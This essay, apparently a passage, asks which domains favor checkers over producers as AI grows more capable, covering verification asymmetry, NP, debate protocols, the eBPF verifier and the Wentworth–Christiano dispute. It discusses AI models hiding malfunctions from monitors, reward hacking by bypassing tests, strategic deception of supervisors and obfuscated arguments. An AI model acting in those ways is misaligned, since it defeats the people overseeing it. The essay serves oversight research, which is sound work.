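# Which domains favor the checker as producers and checkers grow more capable

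## What it means for a domain to favor the checker

Much work is divided between a *producer*, the person or model that makes something, and a *checker*, the person, model or program that judges whether it is sound. The thing being judged is the *artifact*. For example, a programmer changes a file and a colleague reviews the change, or a mathematician writes a proof and a referee reads it. The artifact may contain flaws, and the producer may or may not want the checker to find them.

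A completed sudoku is among the easiest things to check. The solver may spend an hour on trial and error, but the checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the grid matches the printed clues. The check is the same whether a novice or a champion filled in the grid. An essay full of factual claims is near the opposite extreme. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Wei observes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

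The difference comes partly from the *specification*, the statement of what an artifact must satisfy to count as correct. The rules of sudoku are a complete specification. Nobody has one for the essay, which could get every date right and still mislead by omission. Software falls in between. According to *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on AI agents that write code, any checker developers can build is only a proxy for what people want, because people never spell that out fully.

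### Why the supervision of AI depends on checking

Developers train AI models partly by scoring their work, so a scorer who cannot tell good work from bad will reinforce the wrong behavior. In an essay on using AI to automate AI alignment research, Carlsmith adds that good evaluation matters even when nobody trains on the scores, because people who can tell whether a model is doing a task as they want can keep adjusting it until it does. Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

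Checking is harder when a model does work that its supervisors could not have done. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using the protocols proposed for it in production. In one family of proposals, weaker AI systems check stronger ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as a research area but notes that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that would do the overseeing.

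A supervisor who cannot judge an artifact directly can sometimes judge the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a human colleague, since people often have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI model, so supervisors have to rely more on inspecting its output.

### Three questions about who wins

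"This domain favors the checker" can mean at least three things. It can mean that today's checkers usually beat today's producers. It can mean that the checker gains more than the producer when both improve by the same amount. Or it can mean that the checker holds up even across a large *capability gap*, where the producer has much greater general ability. People often infer one of these claims from another, which is not safe to do.

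In one hypothetical case, a bookkeeper slips a false entry into a ledger and an auditor looks for it. In another, a forger paints a fake and an appraiser inspects it. In these examples, everyone working today is a novice. The table gives made-up figures for how many of 100 flawed artifacts the checker catches, with an incorrect sudoku for comparison.

| Artifact | Both novices | Both experts | Expert producer, novice checker |
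|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| Painting | 40 | 70 | 15 |
| Sudoku | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The auditor is ahead today, but training everyone equally helps the bookkeeper more. The appraiser is behind today but gains more than the forger from equal training. Even so, an appraiser who stays a novice while the forger becomes an expert does worst of all. Sudoku is the only case where the same side is ahead today, gains more from equal training, and comes out ahead when only the producer improves.

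A little algebra shows why a capability gap is a separate matter. Suppose each side's skill at the contest rises in a straight line with general ability. A checker of ability *x* has skill *a* + *mx*, and a producer of ability *y* has skill *b* + *ny*. When both have the same ability *s*, the checker's lead is

(*a* − *b*) + (*m* − *n*)*s*.

The sign of this whole expression shows which side is ahead at that level, and the sign of *m* − *n* shows which side gains when both improve equally. If the producer's ability exceeds the checker's by *g*, the checker's lead falls by *ng*. For a given gap, the loss therefore depends on how much extra ability helps the producer, not on the checker's own slope *m*. If extra ability doesn't help the producer, as with the sudoku, the gap doesn't reduce the checker's lead.

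In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of varying strength play oversight games against one another, then fitted lines to both sides' Elo ratings, a measure also used in chess. In one game, the producer hides a malfunction in a working program and the checker inspects the code. The checker's fitted rating started higher, but the producer's rose faster with capability. A debate game showed the opposite pattern, with judges' ratings rising with general capability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. In the code game, however, stronger producers did better because they more often wrote a malfunction that worked at all. Their working malfunctions were no better at escaping the checker than those of weaker producers.

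Some companies come close to equal growth in practice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automatic code reviewer at OpenAI that runs on the same underlying model as the system that writes the code. They expect the raw intelligence of the two to rise in parallel, and they watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks.

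Trend lines measured among today's models could also bend in either direction. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws, growth in investment favors the attacker at low levels and the defender at high ones. For example, a half-built border wall does little because the attacker can walk around it, while a complete wall protects much more than twice as well. This is a theory about conflict and applies to checking only by analogy, but a reviewer with time to read only half of a program is in a position rather like that of a defender with half a wall.

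The *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them, is often used as a proxy for whether a domain favors the checker. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) write in *The Future of Facts* that language models often verify outputs more reliably than they generate them. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* tested models on multiple-choice reasoning, program synthesis and multi-step problems, and often found them less accurate at verifying than at solving. The disagreement matters for training methods that rely on the gap. But both results compare a model with itself, so they cannot show how a checker would do against a stronger producer, let alone a hostile one.

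### Measuring a checker

A checker can err by passing a flawed artifact or by flagging a sound one. *Recall* is the share of real flaws that the checker finds, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound artifacts that it wrongly flags. The two figures need to be read together, because a checker that flags everything has perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 100%. A single accuracy figure can also hide that a checker is better at accepting sound work than at rejecting flawed work. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found this pattern in its models, which is a weakness when the goal is to catch mistakes.

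*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of sound artifacts judged correctly and the share of flawed artifacts judged correctly. Guessing gives 50%. A checker with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate correctly judges 90% of flawed artifacts and 95% of sound ones, so its balanced accuracy is 92.5%.

Suppose the checker reviews 100,000 artifacts, and only 1 in 1,000 is bad.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
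|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 flagged artifacts, 90 (1.8%) are bad, so whoever follows up the flags will look at more than fifty sound artifacts for each bad one. In general, if *b* is the share of artifacts that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). In this example, perfect recall would raise that share only to just under 2%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to about 15%.

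The checker still helps, since about 1 in 9,500 of the artifacts it passes is bad, down from 1 in 1,000 before checking. In a laboratory test where half of the artifacts are bad, about 95% of the same checker's flags would be right, so the test would not reveal the problem. Plain accuracy is also misleading. In the pool of 100,000, a checker that approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

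Statisticians call the neglect of *b* the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the idea to software that monitors computers for break-ins. He assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor, and he expected security officers who saw them repeatedly to start ignoring all alarms. The same arithmetic applies to any rare flaw.

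The OpenAI team drew the same lesson and deliberately gave up some recall to reduce false alarms. They want the chance that a reported bug is real, times what catching it saves, to exceed the effort a person spends confirming it plus the chance that the report is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. For checks that run only during training, where false alarms don't frustrate engineers, they accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

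*Soundness* is a much stronger property than high recall, because a sound checker never accepts anything false. A checker that rejects everything is also sound, so theorists pair soundness with completeness, the requirement that an honest producer can get a true claim accepted. In the theory of interactive proofs, where a checker questions a producer over several rounds, soundness allows a small chance of error that further rounds reduce. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), if a false claim passes each round with probability at most *q*, it passes all *T* rounds with probability at most *q* to the power *T*. If *q* is one half, ten rounds bring the chance below 1 in 1,000.

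Those guarantees do not automatically hold when the checker is a language model. Near the limit of its competence, a model may reject good arguments and miss bad ones, and more rounds would not fix this. In *Trust but Verify*, the model's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, but held up well on chemistry and physics questions from another test.

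### Accidental and planted flaws

Recall is an average over the flaws a tester happened to collect, while soundness covers every artifact a producer could submit, including one designed to get through. The difference matters most when somebody is trying to deceive the checker.

An *accidental flaw* is an error nobody intended, while a *planted flaw* is one that somebody put in on purpose and meant to escape notice. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) made this the first division in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, which catalogs 50 documented flaws. If most flaws are accidental, they reasoned, more code review and testing should work fairly well. If the important ones are malicious, those measures are much less likely to help, and an organization might do better to hire more trustworthy programmers and test its systems by attacking them. Both sorts can be hard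 to find, because planted flaws are deliberately hidden and the accidental flaws that survive testing tend to sit in parts of the program that rarely run. Landwehr and colleagues did not measure how much review helps in each case, and they warned that their examples were not a representative sample.

A checker with 90% recall on accidental flaws misses one in ten. A careless producer hits that blind spot only by chance, but a hostile producer who knows the blind spot can aim for it every time, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to how often the checker will catch that producer's flaws. But a planted flaw has to meet conditions that an honest mistake doesn't. In the code game that Engels and colleagues ran, the altered program had to pass its original tests, fail on an input that the producer chose, and look innocent to the checker.

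Training can blur the line between accidental and planted flaws. A model may learn to cheat its evaluation, for example by bypassing the tests on its code, without any larger plan to deceive. Carlsmith treats this reward hacking as a problem even for AI systems that are not working against people. Because training rewards whatever the checker accepts, the flaws that remain will tend to be ones the checker cannot detect. Recall measured on ordinary accidental flaws would therefore overstate how many of these the checker catches, as it would for planted flaws.

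### Difficulty and cost

Checking can be difficult because it takes ability the checker may lack, or it can merely take a lot of time, labor or money. Wei gives the example of a novel diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Researchers know how to run the trial, so most of the burden is time and money. On a smaller scale, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, but none of the work is hard.

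Philosophy is closer to pure difficulty. Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research, where people can only think about a claim and argue over it, from fields where a single number measures progress and from sciences that can use experiments or formal proof. Disagreements in conceptual research last a long time, and it is not obvious that a bigger budget would end them.

The effort of checking is the easier of the two to change. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests spares a reviewer a lot of tedious reading. Sometimes the producer can do the extra work. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook describes certificates that let anyone quickly confirm that a large number is prime, even though the first proof took a lot of computation. He also points to a limit. One example is enough to show that a problem has a solution, but showing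 that it has none requires somehow knowing that the search went far enough.

That limit applies to checkers themselves. When a checker reports a flaw, they can point to it, and someone else can often confirm it with little effort. A report that an artifact is clean claims that no flaw exists, which is much harder to back up, apart from special cases like the sudoku. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will come to treat a clean automatic review as a guarantee.

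Errors can therefore go uncaught even in a domain where checking is easier than producing, because there can be too much to check. Murray, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes companies whose AI systems produce more code than any individual can realistically audit. The reviewers may be able to find the bugs in any file they open, but code often ships before anyone has reviewed it.

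## The case that checking stays easier than producing

When there is too much code to read before it ships, more reviewers, human or AI, could help as long as reviewing stays easier than writing. Several prominent researchers expect that it will. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that one reason for his optimism was that "evaluation is easier than generation", which he called a very general principle. According to John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, has summed up his view as "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth, who disagrees with Christiano, suspects that the underlying intuition is stronger still, and that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, so people can delegate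 work to AI systems, including research on AI alignment.

The argument has three premises: many valuable tasks have results that someone can check, checking them takes less skill than producing them, and checkers improve too.

### Tasks with checkable results

Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check, and so easy to train AI on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
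3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. A checker can rank many solutions to the same problem, and not just pass or fail them.

Wei's "verifier's law" ties the ease of training to these conditions. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, because fast, clean scores let developers update a model many times and learn a lot from each update. One example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and scores them. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one, which meets all five conditions.

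As evidence, Wei notes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But as Wei also says, a benchmark that failed those conditions would have struggled to become popular, so the popular benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

The law describes how fast producers improve, so it can't show by itself that checkers keep up. It does suggest that producers will improve most on tasks where the producer's ability has little effect on how hard the work is to check, just as a hexagon is no harder to measure when a superhuman system drew it.

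### Checking with less skill

Leike draws much of his case from ordinary life. Soccer fans who could never play professionally can tell who is winning, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies judge their employees' work with far less effort than the work takes. Leike reasons that if those judgments were essentially random, companies that put little effort into them should outcompete those that put in a lot.

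His most detailed evidence comes from peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, though two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, since both committees could be misled by the same well-presented mistake.

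Leike gives exceptions of his own. Shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement matches its label, because that takes laboratory equipment. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard for anyone else to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He also warns that artifacts built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when reviewers don't dare run it, and suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

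### Checkers that improve

The third premise is that AI will help with the checking as well as the producing. Leike cites an experiment in which people found 50% more flaws with a model's help, although the task wasn't hard for people and the model wasn't superhuman. A less encouraging result from the same research is that the small gap between the flaws a model could recognize and the flaws it pointed out didn't shrink in larger models.

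Cunningham (2025) predicts in *LLM verification* that documents will increasingly come with a checklist of properties, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, that several language models have confirmed. Mathematicians and programmers already do something similar with proof checkers and tests.

Leike expects people with AI help to have an advantage over AI producers that are "similarly smart", so his claim is about both sides improving together. He expects the method to work for long enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, but not indefinitely.

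### What NP says about finding and checking

Leike's first example of his principle was mathematical. In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, called a witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

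A standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", each with three parts, and the question is whether any choice of true and false values satisfies them all. You can check a proposed choice by reading down the list once, but to find one with 100 variables, you face about 10³⁰ possibilities.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find, but nobody has proved it. The theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that the field has no viable approach to a proof. Researchers can't even rule out an algorithm that solves SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, in time proportional to the square of the input's length.

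Quick checking in NP also depends on the producer supplying the witness. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no one knows a fast way to recognize the result as a product of exactly two primes. If the producer supplies the primes, the check is quick. A supervisor can therefore reject any artifact that comes without a checkable justification. This is also a common reply to the point that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

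The other requirement is an exact test for success. Wentworth argues that most real problems lack one, and gives the example of choosing the best fridge by his long-term values. Nobody could write down the test, so the theory does not apply to that choice.

NP also favors checkers less than it first appears to. Confirming a reported flaw may be easy, but a checker who isn't given the flaw has to search for it. If P and NP differ, some searches of this kind are intractable.

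### Questioning a stronger party

Some claims, such as the claim that a long 3-SAT list has no solution, have no known short witness. A checker may still be able to test them by asking questions. Suppose a color-blind man holds two balls, and a friend tells him that they are different colors. He puts them behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The friend can always answer correctly if the colors differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical, and is very unlikely to guess right ten times in a row.

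This is an interactive proof. IP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time checker can settle by questioning a more powerful prover. The main result, which Fortnow mentions in *Open No More* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, is that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more. The theorem holds against a dishonest prover of any strength. But it assumes a problem with an exact mathematical definition, random choices that the prover can't foresee, and a checker that makes no mistakes in its own small computation. The prover may also need enormous computing power to get a true claim accepted.

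Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Their central claim is that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Counting primes shows how a debate can reduce a large claim to a small check. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of those counts must be wrong, and the other debater, Bob, picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two, and after ten splits they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each split and test that one number. If the range runs to 2¹⁰⁰, a hundred splits are enough.

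Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer if both debaters play optimally. If one system presents an answer and nobody rebuts it, such a judge can settle only problems in NP. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with an algorithm that never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real training to reach all of PSPACE.

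The judge may not have to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. The debaters in this version also have unlimited computing power, and the outcome depends on the judge getting that one step right.

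Real debaters have limited computing power, and this creates what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can cheaply produce an argument that the honest one can't refute in any reasonable time. Theorists have found partial solutions:

- *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the debater arguing for the right answer has the higher expected score, even with limited computing time and against an opponent free to use any strategy. The honest debater still needs enough time to carry out its side of the protocol.
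- *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers problems that break into parts in a stable way, which roughly means that small errors about the parts don't add up to a large error about the whole. Its guarantee holds on average, so the judge may still get some questions wrong.
- *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems, with a simpler protocol.

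These results are the best theoretical support for the view, because they let a weak judge oversee much stronger systems. No one knows how many everyday questions are stable enough for the last two protocols.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems overturned a widely held belief about how hard it is to find solutions. If P and NP differ, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but the time it needs could still grow fairly slowly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was the stronger conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2 to the power *cn* in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is a positive constant.

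OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Simpler arguments soon appeared, including one that Cook (2026) reported in late November in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

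Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) states that the exponent in OpenAI's running time is at most a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). The factor multiplying *n* shrinks toward zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With the constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the factor is 1 at 65,536 variables and falls to one half only at about 10⁷⁷ variables.

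OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect on finding solutions. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that could fit in any computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers already use.

In theory, 3-SAT can be solved faster than most experts had assumed, while checking a solution still takes a single pass through the list of clauses. The result leaves P versus NP open and doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the old assumption about 3-SAT and no longer hold, although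 their conclusions may still be true.

The refutation weakens one reason for thinking that the gap between finding and checking is large. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, lists reasons for believing that P and NP differ. One is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed. The same was true of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and of two other hardness assumptions that AI refuted at around the same time. Gasarch finds it more compelling that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. None of the refuted assumptions had comparable support. He suggests replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a weaker one, that for some *c* between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2 to the power *n*ᶜ.

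A proof that P equals NP, with algorithms fast enough to use, would close the gap between producing and checking by making solutions easy to find, without making checking harder. Checkers could use the same algorithms to search an artifact efficiently for any kind of flaw that is short and easy to confirm, or to establish that it has none. They could also break codes, so the producer of Leike's encrypted dog would lose the advantage.

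## The case that a strong producer outruns its checker

The argument from NP concerns problems whose solutions are, by definition, quick to check. Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the argument therefore shows checking to be easier than producing only for problems where checking is easy. He gives a counterexample in which producing is trivial and checking is impossible.

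### The halting problem

A programmer can easily write a program that halts, or eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "loops". H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

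The theorem rules out a checker that answers every case correctly, but it allows a sound checker that sometimes declines to answer. For example, a checker could accept programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves, and reject everything else.

Christiano's reply to Wentworth relies on this freedom. Suppose he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. He can't confirm that it will ever halt, so he asks for another. He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is too close to six inches to tell, he can ask for a taller one.

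Wentworth answered that adversarial inputs are a bigger problem than borderline cases. A checker has to work on every input it might receive, and an adversary will look for inputs that fool both the checking procedure and the person relying on it. The right to refuse work helps when the checker is unsure, but not when flawed work looks fine.

Christiano expected that someone else, such as another AI system, could point out the trick. He asked for an example of a software vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has described it. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide bad behavior in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once somebody explained them. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice harder examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak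 evidence that they are rare. This perhaps worries Christiano less than it should worry a checker in other fields because, as he noted, anyone who claims to have found a software vulnerability can prove it by carrying out the attack.

Someone still has to find the flaw, which may be infeasible if the argument is obfuscated. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a version in which a debater splits a question into many smaller ones and answers only one wrongly, and neither side can feasibly work out which.

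### What refusal costs

Linux applies something like Christiano's rule to the halting problem. Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an endless loop could hang the machine. A built-in checker, the eBPF verifier, first examines each program and rejects any that it can't confirm will terminate and use memory safely on all inputs.

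The verifier also rejects good programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte space. The program limits the second record to whatever room the first one leaves, so the two always fit. But the verifier tracks the length of the first record and the limit on the second as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. It calculates that the total could reach 1,600 bytes and rejects the program.

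In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 72 code changes that developers had made to get safe programs past the verifier. In 27 cases, developers had to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's complexity limits. Another project that needed only two programs ended up with seven. Jia and colleagues searched specifically for such changes, so their figures describe how developers respond to wrongful rejections but don't measure how often these happen.

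The producer can reduce the checker's work by supplying a proof. In *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, Sun (2025) proposed to the kernel's developers that the user's side do the heavy reasoning and return a proof that the kernel only has to check. Starovoitov (2025), replying on the kernel mailing list, quoted Sun's result that 403 of 512 previously rejected programs could pass this way. But an adversary can then attack the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker written for Sun's design and showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted. They wrote a replacement and proved in Lean that it is sound.

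Producers can't always prove their answers, even when they are right. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 programs from a software verification competition and asked whether each one terminates on all inputs. A model that answered "no" also had to describe an endless run in a form that a separate tool could check. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, usually gave the right verdict. But the tool accepted their descriptions for only about 41% of their correct "no" answers, so a checker that required valid proof would have rejected the rest.

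That may be justified if mistakes do enough harm. In the competition's scoring, a correct "terminates" earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32, and "unknown" scores zero. If *p* is the chance that a program terminates, accepting it beats answering "unknown" only when 2*p* is greater than 32(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be above 94%. More generally, if accepting a sound artifact brings a benefit *B* and accepting a flawed one does harm *H*, the checker should accept only when *p* is above *H* / (*B* + *H*). As the harm grows, this threshold approaches 1, and the checker has to refuse almost anything it can't prove sound.

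Refusing work that is hard to check does little harm when an easily checked version would do the job nearly as well. Many websites let users format their posts in markdown, a simple notation, but not in HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to confirm that a piece of HTML is harmless. Most users lose little from this restriction. Refusal does much more harm when the most valuable work is also the hardest to check, as with a research idea that no one on the checking side understands yet.

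A checker can sometimes accept an artifact provisionally. Rex, a system by Jia and colleagues, uses a timer to stop programs that run too long instead of trying to prove that they terminate. This works because a program that runs slightly too long does little damage.

### Defects that nobody looks for

Wentworth's broader case, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, starts from ordinary shopping. He guesses that if he deeply researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a defect that buyers don't see. For instance, a badly placed screen makes people hold their necks at an awkward angle without thinking about it, and when their necks hurt hours later, the cause isn't obvious.

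He expects the same to happen when people delegate AI alignment research to AI systems. The work would look good on everything the people delegating it knew to check and fail on something else. He thinks such delegation has a real chance of success, but doesn't expect it to usually work.

More money doesn't solve the problem if the buyer can't recognize expertise. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), Wentworth points out that Louis XV died of smallpox in 1774, the same year a dairy farmer used cowpox to protect his family from the disease. The king could have afforded any treatment but had no way to tell which one worked.

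Wentworth tested one of his consumer examples. Many portable air conditioners have a single hose that blows hot air out of the window, which causes warm outdoor air to leak in elsewhere. He thought a second hose, to draw in outdoor air for the machine's own use, would help so much that no informed buyer would go without it. He predicted that adding one would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures by at least 50%. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), he reports that a second hose made of cardboard increased it by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high.

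However, the room stayed much cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off. Compared with that baseline, the machine on high cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two. Wentworth told readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the data. He still stood by his conclusion, because a second hose would add at most $20 to a product that costs $300 to $500. Commenters replied that shops sell both kinds, and that one hose had been enough to cool the room to about 66°F on a hot day.

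The experiment illustrates how hard checking can be. Wentworth knew which defect he was looking for, and the measure he had picked in advance still mostly failed to capture it. The experiment is weak evidence that buyers are badly served, and it can't show how common such defects are.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection in the comments on Wentworth's essay. He argued that the disputed claim is that checking is *easier* than producing, and that a refrigerator with hidden defects doesn't refute it unless building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the defects. This is a fair point about relative difficulty, but a supervisor who relies on an artifact also needs to know whether the check is good enough, and a check can be much easier than the work and still miss important defects.

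### One flaw against many checks

Wentworth argues that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. He writes that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one error meant a death sentence. When every flaw matters, the checker fails if the producer gets even one past it. Christiano agrees that an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to cover everything, and thinks this explains nearly all the cases where checking is hard.

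Suppose a checker has a 95% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, and a producer plants 20. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one flaw will probably get through. But the checker is almost certain to find at least one. If finding one flaw is enough to reject the whole artifact and investigate its producer, planting many flaws is a poor strategy.

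Repetition can reverse the advantage in a similar way. Christiano says that delegation requires only that fraud carry a "meaningful probability of being caught." If a fraud has to continue for 30 months and has a 10% chance of discovery each month, it has about a 4% chance of lasting, because the producer has to escape detection every month and the checker has to catch it just once. The checker gains this advantage only if discovery has consequences. Letting an adversary resubmit flawed work without penalty is dangerous, because a checker that misses 5% of it will pass it after 20 attempts on average.

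Checking the same artifact several times can also help. Five reviewers who each have a 40% chance of spotting a flaw will catch it 92% of the time if their misses are independent. Sultan and colleagues tried a version of this by sampling ten answers from a model and replacing any split verdict with "unknown". The competition score of one model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 225 to 2,895, while its share of "unknown" results rose from 2% to 23%. But ten runs of one model would add nothing against a producer who had found a blind spot they all shared.

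Neither kind of repetition helps much if the first success is irreversible. Wentworth argues that people can't safely outsource the alignment of an AI system if their survival depends on even one property that is hard to verify. His candidates for such a property include whether the system is strategically deceiving them and whether it will build another AI.

One commenter replied that deception takes many forms, some of them detectable. If developers catch a model in a simple deception, they learn something about its training process and can change it. Another commenter warned that the evidence can look reassuring until a sudden failure, as it did for investors in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Early catches are useful only if a producer that would deceive its supervisors about something important first deceives them about smaller things.

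### Five points in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to what each side assumes about the work and the conditions for checking it:

1. **Whether a full specification exists.** The theorems that favor checkers assume one. Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor who returns a large amount of C code. Writing down formally what the code should do could take as much work as writing the code, and the buyer may not know precisely what they want.
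2. **Whether flaws are accidental or planted.** Most everyday examples of easy checking involve producers who are trying to do good work. Wentworth's argument about inputs is strongest when a producer is searching for whatever the checker will miss.
3. **What the checker can see or look up.** A reader of a biology paper can look for signs of manipulated statistics, but often can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is true. Wentworth also describes a product that fails if any one of 100 workers makes a mistake. When it fails, a worker who sees only the outcome can't tell who was responsible.
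4. **Whether the checker may refuse.** Christiano's reply to the halting example requires a checker who can wait for a clearer artifact. A supervisor who has to choose among the available options, or who faces a competitor willing to accept riskier work, may not be able to.
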